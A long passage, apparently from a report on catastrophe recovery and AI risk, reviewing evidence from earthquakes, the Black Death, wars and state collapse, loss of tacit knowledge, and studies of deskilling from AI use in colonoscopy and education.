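Italy offers a comparison in which the national government stayed in place. In 1976 an earthquake killed about 1,000 people in Friuli, in the north-east, and in 1980 another killed nearly 3,000 in Irpinia, in the south. The state sent large sums to both regions. In *Natural disasters, growth and institutions*, Barone and Mocetti (2014) compared each region's income per person over the next two decades with that of a synthetic control.

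Neither earthquake had much effect on output in the first few years, apparently because of the aid. Barone and Mocetti estimated that both regions would have lost output without it. After 20 years, income per person in the region around Friuli was higher than in its synthetic control, while in the region around Irpinia it was lower. Most of the difference came from productivity, the amount a region produces with a given quantity of labour and equipment.

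Barone and Mocetti suggest that an earthquake and the aid that follows can raise or lower a region's productivity. Firms may replace the old premises they lost with better ones, making the region more efficient than before. But aid can also feed corruption, distort markets and erode trust between citizens. Reconstruction money helps the best builders grow if they win contracts by building well, but if contracts depend on knowing an official, the money goes to well-connected firms and competent ones without connections may go out of business.

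The two regions differed in many ways. Irpinia suffered more deaths, and the south of Italy was much poorer than the north long before 1980. Barone and Mocetti therefore also looked at the quality of regional institutions before the earthquakes, and found that the bad outcome was more likely where that quality had been low. The earthquakes cannot have caused these differences in quality, which already existed. More recently, Zampollo (2025) worked at a much smaller scale, combining 11 indicators of how well local governments are run into an index for almost every Italian municipality. The study found that administrative quality materially affects economic and population outcomes after natural disasters.

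The effects of good government are still hard to separate from those of wealth. *Banking Development and the Economic Impact of Natural Disasters* (Peruzzi, 2026) reviews earlier research that traces the varying effects of disasters to both institutions and prior economic development. Wealthier countries usually have better institutions, so a study that finds an effect of one may be partly measuring the effect of the other.

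Ricciardi argues in *Il terremoto «politico»* that the Irpinia earthquake also contributed to the rise of the Northern League, a party that built its identity on northern resentment of the south. A comparison between regions cannot detect an effect on national politics.

### Kobe's missing income

Good institutions and outside help were not enough for Kobe to recover fully from the earthquake of 17 January 1995. Japan was rich and well governed, and most of the country was unharmed. The earthquake killed more than 6,400 people, completely destroyed over 100,000 buildings and caused between $95 billion and $147 billion of damage. Yet for years economists and journalists cited the city as proof of how fast a modern economy can recover, because manufacturing had returned to 98 per cent of its expected level within 15 months. The economist George Horwich argued that as long as enough knowledgeable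 people survive, buildings and machines reappear "almost spontaneously".

duPont and Noy (2013), in *What happened to Kobe?*, tested that view by comparing Hyogo, the prefecture that contains Kobe, with a mix of other Japanese prefectures. Many people left at first, but the population was almost back to its expected level within five years. Income per person even rose above its expected path during the reconstruction. Then it fell behind. By 2003 it was 9 per cent below the estimate for a Hyogo without an earthquake, and by 2008 it was 12 per cent below, a shortfall of 400,000 yen per person. From 1996 to 2008 the prefecture lost about $172 billion in all, which is more than the highest estimate of the original damage. In their published article, duPont and Noy (2015) call the conventional wisdom about Kobe "wrong".

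Local government spending rose by at least 15 per cent each year after the disaster, so rebuilding did not obviously lack money. DuPont and Noy regard their figure as a minimum for the loss in Kobe itself, because Hyogo also includes areas that the earthquake barely damaged.

Hyogo's population recovered in about five years, but after 13 years its income was still below what it would have been without the earthquake. Researchers measured the recovery of Japan's bombed cities mainly by population. Some of those cities may also have regained their population while residents earned less than they would have without the bombing.

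A later study, *The Long-Run Socio-Economic Consequences of a Large Disaster* (duPont, Noy and colleagues, 2015), used data on 1,719 Japanese cities, towns and wards. It estimated Kobe's population without the earthquake from a weighted average of Kitakyushu (45 per cent), Sapporo (40 per cent), Nagoya (14 per cent) and Yokohama (1 per cent). After 15 years, Kobe's population was only about 2 per cent below this estimate, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But taxable income remained lower and unemployment higher, and the city had lost manufacturing jobs and gained service jobs, which typically pay less.

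Nishinomiya, a damaged city between Kobe and Osaka, ended up with about 10 per cent more people than it would have had without the earthquake. Many of the newcomers apparently left central Kobe and found work in Osaka, which the earthquake had affected only mildly. Osaka helped survivors earn a living but also drew jobs away from central Kobe, so outside help may do more for people than for the city they come from.

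Other economists dispute that the earthquake caused the loss. Fujiki and Hsiao (2015), in *Disentangling the effects of multiple treatments*, tried to separate the earthquake's effect from other changes in Hyogo's economy. They found no lasting damage from it and attribute the persistent shortfall to structural change in the prefecture. The timing fits either explanation. The loss grew after the main rebuilding, which could mean that public spending had masked the damage for a few years or that Hyogo's older industries were declining for unrelated reasons. duPont and colleagues reply that the cities they compared with Kobe also went through Japan's general shift from manufacturing to services, and that Kobe shifted further. That makes an effect of the earthquake more plausible, although a decline specific to Kobe would produce the same pattern.

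Policy may have contributed to Kobe's later downturn, even though the city was well governed. Okuyama (2015) writes in *The Rise and Fall of the Kobe Economy from the 1995 Earthquake* that the ten-year reconstruction plans aimed to continue development projects from before the disaster rather than restore earlier conditions. He thinks this choice may have deepened the downturn, though he expected it to support growth in the long run. Insurance may matter too. Few of Kobe's losses were insured, and duPont and Noy cite research suggesting that places with more insurance recover better.

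### Foreign aid in Haiti and Indonesia

Haiti had a weak state and the promise of a great deal of foreign money. The earthquake of January 2010 killed more than 20,000 people per million inhabitants, up to five times the rate in Nicaragua in 1972. A few months later, Cavallo and colleagues calculated that if Haiti suffered the average loss from the four worst disasters they had studied, its income per person in 2020 would be about $1,060, compared with $1,410 without the earthquake. They expected no lasting loss in Chile, where one of the strongest earthquakes ever recorded struck in February 2010 and killed 342 people out of 17 million, by the government's count at the time.

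The forecast for Haiti depends heavily on Iran and Nicaragua. Had the researchers used only Honduras and the Dominican Republic, they would have predicted little or no loss. Haiti's death rate was also so far above that of any country in the sample that we can't have much confidence in either prediction. We can't simply check the forecast against what Haitians earned in 2020, because political turmoil in the intervening years also affected their incomes.

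Haiti does not prove that aid cannot work without a capable government, because a slow recovery there could reflect too little money as well as poor use of it. In 2013, duPont and Noy judged that the country was unlikely to receive what reconstruction required, despite the donor conferences and the huge international effort.

Indonesia's experience suggests that poor places can recover with help. Gignoux and Menendez (2014) studied a series of earthquakes in rural Indonesia and found that people lost income at first, recovered after two to five years, and after six to twelve years were better off than they would have been without the earthquakes. Farmers replaced their productive assets and public infrastructure improved, apparently in part because of outside aid. However, these earthquakes mainly destroyed physical assets, while a disaster as deadly as Haiti's would also leave far fewer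 people to use the aid.

### Turkey since 2023

The earthquakes of 6 February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, or about 600 per million inhabitants, well above the threshold that Cavallo and colleagues used for the worst 1 per cent of disasters. The Turkish state kept working. By the government's count, it has completed and delivered 455,357 homes and business premises, as reported in TRT Haber's *6 Şubat depremleri sonrası 455 bin 357 bağımsız bölüm tamamlanıp teslim edildi*.

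In the badly damaged province of Hatay, the state had delivered 153,755 units by August 2026 (133,685 homes, 12,868 village houses and 7,202 business premises), according to ministry figures in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bakan Kurum Hatay'da yeniden siftah yapan esnafın görüntülerini paylaştı*. In July 2026 the provincial disaster agency was closing some of its container settlements as families left, but it was still housing people waiting for a permanent home, as Anadolu Ajansı's *AFAD* reports. Experts interviewed in Gürkan's (2026) Daily Sabah article, *Türkiye looks beyond reconstruction to build disaster-ready cities*, saw a chance to build greener and more resilient cities but said that funding and skilled workers were needed.

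Three and a half years is quick for so much construction, but the figures come from the ministry in charge of the work and cover only buildings. Rebuilt facilities can be used less than before. Kobe's port was back to 98 per cent of its capacity by March 1997, yet through 2009 the yearly number of cargo ships never exceeded 87.7 per cent of its earlier level. It will take another decade or more to establish how many of Hatay's residents and employers return and what they earn.

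Earthquakes strengthen the case, only hinted at by the bombing research, that surviving institutions help determine what happens after a shock. The evidence from Kobe suggests, though, that even good institutions may not bring a full recovery. A shortfall like Kobe's matters less for the largest AI risks, because a society can remain 12 per cent poorer than expected without losing its future, which would leave Q unchanged. Nicaragua and Iran are the more worrying precedents, because their deeper losses came with a change in who held power.

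## Loss of people and of knowledge

Most of Japan's bombed cities kept nearly all their people, and even the Haitian earthquake killed only a little over 2 per cent of the country's population. These cases hardly test whether a society can recover after losing many of its people or its know-how. An epidemic can kill people of every trade, while a purge may remove only a few people whose skills are rare. Skills can also fade without any deaths if machines take over the work and people stop practising it.

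### The Black Death

The plague reached the Sicilian port of Messina on Genoese ships in October 1347 and spread across Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the average death rate at 40 per cent across 274 places with surviving estimates. The plague left houses, roads, livestock and fields unharmed, which made it close to the reverse of an air raid in economic terms, and no government sent aid afterwards.

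The Black Death killed about 60 per cent of people in Venice and Florence, while Milan was almost untouched. It killed 80 per cent in Trento and 45 per cent in nearby Verona. A city's size, density and trade links do not predict how many of its people died. Because the differences were largely due to chance, economists can compare hard-hit cities with those that lost fewer people, much as Davis and Weinstein compared bombed and unbombed cities in Japan.

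Recovery from the plague took far longer than recovery in Japan. In a sample of 165 cities, a city that lost 10 per cent of its people to the plague was on average still 8.7 per cent smaller in 1400, half a century later. By 1500 the typical city had returned to its pre-plague population. The countryside around the hardest-hit cities needed about another century, according to *How Black Death changed Europe's cities*, a VoxEU summary of the same research.

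Some cities recovered much faster. Barcelona lost 36 per cent of its people and regained its former population in five years. Lübeck lost 30 per cent and took ten years, and Venice lost 60 per cent and took 25. Migrants made up the losses, since deaths normally outnumbered births in medieval towns. York admitted 365 per cent more freemen in the plague year, and Orvieto offered newcomers automatic citizenship and ten years without taxes. Cities on coasts, rivers and old Roman roads drew the most people, which supports Davis and Weinstein's view that a good location helps a city recover.

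Other places never recovered. Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 inhabitants before the plague and 3,000 in 1377. Narbonne shrank to insignificance. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500, although the plague itself emptied few of them. Most declined gradually as peasants left for better opportunities in cities that were short of workers. Jedwab and colleagues found that English counties where fewer people had died had more deserted villages, because they lost people to the places where wages had risen most.

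The cities therefore recovered partly at the expense of the countryside. England had around five million people in 1300 and still only about three million in 1500. One reason is that the plague kept returning for two and a half centuries, so the first condition for recovery, an end to the shock, was not met. An engineered pandemic could hinder recovery in the same way if the disease became permanently established.

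In the first two years after the Black Death struck, crops went unharvested and real wages in England fell by about a fifth. Later, each worker had more land and could demand better pay, and English wages rose until the middle of the 15th century. But fewer people also meant smaller markets and less specialised work. In Spain, where land had never been scarce, income per person fell.

Modern survivors could expect to gain less from having more land each. Jedwab and colleagues cite a calculation for today's poor countries, where land and natural resources account for about 30 per cent of income. Halving the population of such a country, with technology unchanged, would make the remaining people 26 per cent richer on average. In an industrial economy, where the share might be 5 per cent, the same formula gives a gain of only about 4 per cent. The loss of specialised suppliers and customers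 could easily outweigh that gain.

Egypt's farms depended on irrigation works that needed a certain amount of labour to maintain, however many people they fed. After the plague, too few workers remained to keep them in repair, so flooding followed and harvests shrank. Some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs harder still, and real wages in Cairo fell while those in England rose. A power grid or city water system is more like Egypt's canals than England's rain-fed fields, because a crew below some minimum size cannot safely run half of it. A society might keep most of its population after a catastrophe and still lose such systems.

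Europe's knowledge seems to have survived the plague well. Book production per person and the number of universities both increased afterwards. Most medieval trades had practitioners in many towns, so even a 40 per cent death rate usually left somebody who could teach the trade.

Some cities, however, lost skills because they attacked their Jewish residents. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities before the plague. Christians blamed Jews for the disease, and killed or expelled about half of these communities. Almost all Jewish men were literate, unlike most Christians, and many Jews worked as merchants, bankers or doctors. Cities that committed pogroms during the plague grew 30 per cent more slowly per century than cities that protected their Jewish residents. The cities that committed pogroms may also have been badly run in other ways, so the loss of skills may not explain the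 whole difference.

### Scientists and buildings in Nazi Germany

German universities allow a cleaner comparison between losing skilled people and losing buildings, because they lost both within about a decade. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Allied bombs later wrecked many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares science departments in Germany and Austria by how much of their staff and buildings they had lost.

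It is usually hard to tell whether good scientists make a department productive or a productive department attracts good scientists. The comparison avoids this problem because neither the dismissals nor the bombing was a response to a department's research. The regime dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, and whether a bomb hit a chemistry building had nothing to do with the quality of its chemists.

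| | Immediate fall in research output | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Department loses 10% of its human capital (its scientists) | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| Department loses 10% of its physical capital (its buildings) | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall disappeared |

A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ. If their output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a department from the middle of a ranking of 100 down about eight places, and the loss of buildings would move it down about two. Losing people thus had four times the effect at first, and the gap widened with time. Bombed departments had caught up by the 1960s, but the dismissals still depressed research in 1980, almost 50 years after they began.

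The effect lasted a long time even though universities could fill the empty posts. Waldinger found that losing the most eminent scientists did the greatest harm, because they had attracted other good researchers. Without them, departments made weaker appointments, which made it harder to attract good people later. Agglomeration had helped Hiroshima recover, as shopkeepers returned to the centre because they expected others to do so. At the much smaller scale of a university department, it prevented recovery, because a promising physicist had little reason to join a department that had lost its best scientists.

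The result supports Horwich's claim about Kobe, that buildings and machines reappear if enough knowledgeable people survive. But the fourfold difference is a poor guide to a whole economy, because research depends unusually heavily on a few exceptional people, while a bakery or a building firm can usually hire a competent replacement. Research equipment may also be easier to replace than a factory's. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, note that the quick recovery Waldinger found fits the case of basic laboratory equipment, which universities can readily buy. A country that lost its only particle accelerator, or its only plant for making large electrical transformers, might take much longer to recover.

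The German case may understate the danger. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or the United States, so their knowledge was not lost to the world. If scientists died on the same scale everywhere, their knowledge would not survive abroad in this way. Comparing departments, like comparing bombed cities, also misses any damage that all of them shared. If the dismissals made German science as a whole less attractive to foreigners, departments that dismissed nobody would have suffered too.

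The parts of an economy most like a physics department are those where only a few people can do a vital job. In these parts, the number of survivors is a poor measure of the damage, because a disaster that kills one person in a thousand could still kill everyone who knows how a particular machine works.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Libraries cannot fully protect a society against such losses, because much technical skill is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports, they define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy by "impersonal means" such as documents, and tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

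The physics of nuclear weapons is in textbooks, but technological skill mattered as much as nuclear physics in developing the first ones. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built them, expected the difficulty to be in producing plutonium and enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would not be challenging enough. The laboratory ended up employing thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that had looked minor to the physicists.

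In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one. The drawings and equations would remain, but a new team would have to relearn much of what the first designers had discovered. Designers relied on judgement to decide which departures from a tested design were safe and how far to trust a computer calculation. They developed this judgement over years of working beside older designers and seeing how their designs performed in tests. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way of making disarmament harder to reverse.

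The Los Alamos team had no earlier bomb to learn from and still built one in a little over two years. Anyone trying again would at least know that a bomb can be built. A society that loses tacit knowledge can therefore still regain a technology with time and effort, provided that it has trained physicists, laboratories and money to spare for failed attempts. After a collapse those could be missing too, and people who must grow enough food by next winter cannot spend years relearning how to make fertiliser.

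### Henrich's model and the Tasmanian case

A well-known model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich addresses whether a small group of survivors would keep even the skills it starts with. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues from archaeological remains and early European accounts that the island's societies lost a series of valuable technologies over some 8,000 years, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

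In the model, every member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. A typical copy falls short of the original. Copies also vary, however, and now and then a learner gets lucky or has a good idea and surpasses the teacher. More learners mean more chances of such a success, and the next generation can then copy it. In words, the formula is:

average change in skill per generation = spread of the copies × (0.577 + natural logarithm of the number of learners) − usual shortfall of a copy

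The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the curve Henrich uses to describe the copies. If the result is positive, the skill improves over the generations. If it is negative, the skill decays, even though everyone is trying to learn from the best. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain a skill:

| Usual shortfall of a copy | Learners needed to maintain the skill |
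|---|---|
| 5 times the spread | About 83 |
| 7 times the spread | About 620 |
| 9 times the spread | About 4,550 |

A community of 5,000 could just maintain the hardest skill in the table. If a disaster reduced it to 1,000, that skill would begin to decline, while the other two would keep improving. This is how the model accounts for the mixed Tasmanian record, in which people kept simple skills and lost complex ones. The formula leaves out a further risk to small groups. *Model 9*, an online tutorial that rebuilds Henrich's model, explains that they are more likely to lose a skill by chance, for instance if the only two people who have it die young.

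The formula counts only learners who are in contact with one another. Suppose that 800,000 people survive a catastrophe, the lower figure in Rodriguez's estimates. If they can all learn from one another, then under the formula they can maintain skills with a shortfall of up to about 14 times the spread. If they live in isolated groups of 500, the limit is about 7 times the spread. A surviving road or radio network could therefore help preserve technical knowledge as much as a large increase in the number of survivors would.

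Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, points out that the mathematics of Henrich's model relies on strong assumptions about how skill is distributed and how carefully learners choose whom to copy. In real communities, people often learn from a parent, who is rarely the best toolmaker in the group. Vaesen tested weaker assumptions and found that Henrich's model largely held up, though a related model of early human history did not.

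The archaeological objections are more damaging. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a reply to Henrich's defence of his work, argues that models of this kind contradict what researchers know about hunter-gatherers, and that the Tasmanian evidence does not validate them. Critics say the data do not show that larger groups have more complex tools, as they should if population size determined complexity. Climate and the risk of going hungry may matter more. Tasmanians may also have stopped making some equipment because it was no longer worth the trouble, for instance if hunting on land fed them better than fishing. If so, the change was a sensible choice and is not evidence that small populations forget what they need.

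We cannot use Tasmania to estimate how many survivors a modern society would need. Even on Henrich's account, the losses took thousands of years in a society without writing, and survivors with books would have more knowledge to lose and better means of keeping it. His model is more useful as a general explanation of how a skill can decline without anyone deciding to abandon it, because too few people are learning it from too few good teachers. That could happen in a country of 50 million people if only 30 were learning a particular job.

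### Measured loss of skill from AI use

AI use might cause a loss of knowledge without any deaths. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through disuse. In a survey of American health workers reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Measurements of actual skill loss are much scarcer.

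The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare how the same doctors performed without it before and after they had become used to it.

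The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the following three months, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The rate fell by six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who become used to AI may grow less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

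The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. A busier doctor may look less carefully, but the study had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, and an unusually good three months would probably have been followed by a more ordinary result anyway. The fall was also much larger among the five female doctors, from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, than among the 14 men. The men's rate went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

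*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also notes that the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and that the number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, barely changed. That is hard to reconcile with a real loss of ability. An earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI assistance did not improve detection.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. They carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of five millimetres or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

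| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting point. Six doctors did worse than before, five did better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The harm may therefore fade once a doctor has to work unaided again.

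That would be encouraging, but the trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which took roughly two years, and their progress could have hidden any skill they lost to AI. Some of them also performed very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues gives some further support to the optimistic reading, as it found that unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal", though ordinary gains in experience may again have hidden a loss.

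Randomised experiments outside medicine establish cause and effect more firmly, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading tasks. People who used an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes and then had to continue alone did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so the worse results probably reflect a change in effort or habit more than a loss of knowledge.

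AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems during practice but then scored 17 per cent worse than other students in an exam without it. A second group, whose AI tutor guided them towards solutions instead of supplying answers, did far better in practice and no worse in the exam. In programming, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people with access to AI learned unfamiliar software tools less well, and how they used the AI seemed to matter.

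Together, these studies show that using AI can make people worse at working without it and hold back their learning, but that neither effect is inevitable. None of the studies follows workers who have relied on AI for 10 or 20 years, the situation that matters most for recovery from a catastrophe.

### Dependence, and when retraining would help

Over such a long period, a society could lose essential knowledge while every visible measure of its performance improved. Suppose a power company has 40 operators who can restart the grid by hand after a blackout, and it installs an AI system that does the job faster. Two operators retire each year, and their replacements learn only to supervise the AI. After ten years, 20 people can still do the work by hand, and after 20 years nobody can. Meanwhile, the lights stay on, the company saves money on training, and its buildings and staff numbers do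 not change. An inspector would notice the loss only by asking the staff to restart the grid without the AI.

If a cyberattack disables the AI in the tenth year, or the government shuts it down because it has become dangerous, the company still has 20 experienced operators. They may be out of practice, but if each can train one recruit within a year, the company will have 40 operators again. By the 20th year, it has only manuals and perhaps some retired staff. Without the retired staff, recruits would have to learn whatever the manuals leave out by trial and error, while hospitals and water pumps need power immediately. The same shutdown could therefore be a costly inconvenience in the tenth year but a disaster in the 20th.

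*AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as simple to remedy in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. This is plausible for a doctor who examined thousands of patients before AI arrived, but less so for a generation that never learned the skill and would need teachers as well as practice. Retraining therefore requires that some capable people remain, which a country can ensure fairly cheaply by having a minority of workers do the job unaided at regular intervals. Retraining also takes time. A hospital can postpone routine colonoscopies for months while its doctors regain their confidence, but a city's water supply has to keep running while its operators retrain.

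Retraining also works only if people could once do the job. If AI systems come to run a network that is too fast or complicated for any human operator, practice will not restore manual control. The company would have to build a simpler network, which would take materials as well as skill, and the new network might serve fewer customers. People in that position may reasonably hesitate to switch off an AI system they no longer trust, because they know what they would lose. Their dependence then weakens their control over the system well before any disaster.

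## Collapsed states and broken institutions

Skilled survivors can do little if nobody can pay them, protect their tools or settle their disputes. Societies do these things through institutions, which are lasting sets of rules and the people who get others to follow them. Examples include courts, currencies, tax offices and village councils that share out irrigation water.

A state collapses when no authority can any longer tax, judge or keep order across most of its territory. This usually doesn't happen when a government changes, even violently, because the new leaders inherit the same police, courts and tax offices. After a defeat in war, foreign rulers may take over and abolish the army while clerks go on registering births and judges go on enforcing debts. Japan's state survived defeat in 1945, while Somalia's had collapsed by 1991, even though far more of Japan's buildings were in ruins.

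### How disorder slows rebuilding

Suppose a flour mill costs $100,000 to build and earns $15,000 a year. It pays for itself in just under seven years if the owner can count on keeping it. But if gunmen have a one-in-five chance of seizing it each year, she can expect to keep it for about five years and earn $75,000, so she does not build it. A trader who sells a sack of grain within a week runs far less risk. Insecurity therefore most discourages people from building mills, wells and power stations, which a ruined society needs most.

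*The Economic Costs of Conflict* (Mueller, 2013) reviews a study that found this pattern in the Indian state of Punjab. During the insurgency of 1981 to 1993, farmers in areas with killings cut their investment in wells by between 6 and 28 per cent. They cut spending on fertiliser, which brings returns much sooner, by less. Expectations also matter. House prices in Belfast rose by between 6 and 17 per cent after the Downing Street Declaration of 1993, a British and Irish statement that made peace more likely, even though nothing had been repaired.

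A government that cannot protect property soon has less to tax. Imai and Weinstein (2000), in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Civil War*, trace much of the war's economic damage to weaker public finances and to a fall in private investment as owners move their money abroad. Military spending also rises, from 2.8 per cent of output in peacetime to 5.0 per cent during a civil war in the average developing country, according to figures that Mueller cites. That leaves less money for police and courts, which makes property still less secure.

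Without courts, contracts depend on trust. If neither side can sue, a builder wants the money before starting and the customer wants to wait until the roof is on. Relatives may still do business, but strangers often will not, and a modern economy consists largely of dealings between strangers. One study in Mueller's review found that the most intense civil wars cut a country's international trade by 40 per cent, with no recovery, even after allowing for the country's lower income. An AI-assisted cyberattack that corrupted land registers and bank records could cause some of the same trouble without a war, because people could not prove what they owned or were owed.

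People also flee the country. Mueller estimates that more than 22 do so for every battle death in an average civil war. Those with savings or a profession that foreign employers recognise have the best chance of settling abroad, so a country may lose many of its doctors and engineers. Even after the war ends, they may stay abroad if they have jobs, houses and children at school there.

Some people come to depend on the disorder for their income. Piracy off Somalia raised the cost of shipping through the area by between 8 and 12 per cent, and this extra cost was far more than the pirates earned. Everyone else would have been better off paying the pirates to stop, but no one could enforce such a deal. A militia that lives by charging lorries at a checkpoint has similar reasons to oppose a police force that would remove the checkpoint.

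### National economies after wars and crises

The most hopeful evidence comes from countries that lost wars to other countries. In *The Costs of Major Wars*, Organski and Kugler (1977) studied how winners, losers and neutral countries fared in 32 cases from the two world wars. The wars made little lasting difference to winners and neutrals. The losers fell behind at first, but the effects of defeat faded within 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor.

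Later research on a wider range of crises found weaker recoveries. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output partly rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises or the other political crises they examined. In a later summary, *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, Cerra and Saxena (2018) put the lasting loss at 10 per cent of output after a banking crisis and 5 per cent after a balance of payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency. The loss follows a banking crisis even though the crisis destroys no factories. Some of the measured loss may be an illusion, though, because a boom often comes before a bust, and the country could not have sustained its boom-time output anyway.

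In a blog post on the 2008 study, the economist Blattman highlighted countries where a civil war coincided with a turn towards authoritarian rule. Output there fell three times as far, and the loss was very persistent. Blattman guessed that the decline of institutions had deterred investors permanently, whereas after a civil war alone they return to replace what the fighting destroyed.

Mueller (2012), in a comment on *Growth Dynamics*, showed that the study's comparatively optimistic result for civil wars rested on coding that misrepresented their effect. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18 per cent, more than any of the other crises. This figure depends on how civil war is defined. In his 2013 report, Mueller simulated a four-year war with two standard data sets and found a loss of about 11 per cent with one and about 18 per cent with the other. In both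 cases the country then regained only four or five percentage points. Allowing for statistical error, the loss could be from 7 to 22 per cent.

The broadest study is the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *The Economics of War and Peace* (2022), which draws on a database of more than 700 wars between 1816 and 2014, each with at least 1,000 deaths in battle a year. The bank's economists took wars that had cut income per person by at least 5 per cent and compared each country with a synthetic control made up of countries at peace. Income caught up with the control's within five years in 29 per cent of cases and within ten years in about a third. In almost half, it was still lower after 25 years.

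These results conflict less than they seem to. The losers in the world wars included some of the most industrialised and best administered countries on Earth, while the EBRD's sample includes every kind of state. The studies also measured recovery differently. Organski and Kugler compared each country with its own earlier trend. A country whose economy was already in trouble, as Armenia's and Azerbaijan's were before they went to war in the 1990s, can return to that trend and still be doing badly. By the EBRD's stricter test, even Japan took 15 years to catch up.

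Many countries also never get a long enough peace. The EBRD found that 53 per cent of civil wars were followed by another war within six years, and that only about a fifth of all wars led to 25 years of peace. Countries that return to war don't meet the first condition of rebound, that the shock has ended. *The Aftermath of Civil War* (Chen, Loayza and Reynal-Querol, 2007) examined 41 countries with internal wars and concentrated on cases where peace held. Mueller reports its conclusion that such countries can recover and even improve. Because of that focus, the study offers little evidence about how likely peace is to last.

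*The economic consequences of war* (Chupilkin and Kóczán, 2022), a background paper for the EBRD's study, gives the best statistical clue that institutions account for part of the difference. It covers only wars on a country's own soil. Five years after an interstate war, income per person was about two percentage points below the synthetic control, compared with about ten points after a civil war. Both kinds of war reduced the population and the stock of buildings and machines by amounts that were not clearly different. The gap came from productivity, which fell after civil wars. A factory that is standing and staffed but cannot get reliable deliveries, credit or electricity would appear in the figures as lower productivity.

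The shortfall in a country's income also depended heavily on who won. It was at most about five points when the government defeated the rebels, but reached 17 points when the rebels won. This fits the earlier finding that earthquakes did lasting harm to national income only where revolutions followed.

None of this proves that broken institutions caused the slow recoveries. Civil wars tend to start in countries that already have weak governments, and the EBRD found that these countries had higher inflation even before the fighting. Chupilkin and Kóczán's second statistical method does not resolve this either, because they write that interstate wars more often left lasting losses, but their table shows the opposite. But their main estimates probably understate the harm, because they left out wars that followed one another within five years and needed several years of economic data, which collapsed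 states have often stopped collecting.

### Japan and West Germany under occupation

Japan and West Germany are the best-known examples of the phoenix factor. In 1945 both countries surrendered, lost their empires and armies, and came under foreign rule. But neither experienced anything like the collapse of public order that Somalia later did.

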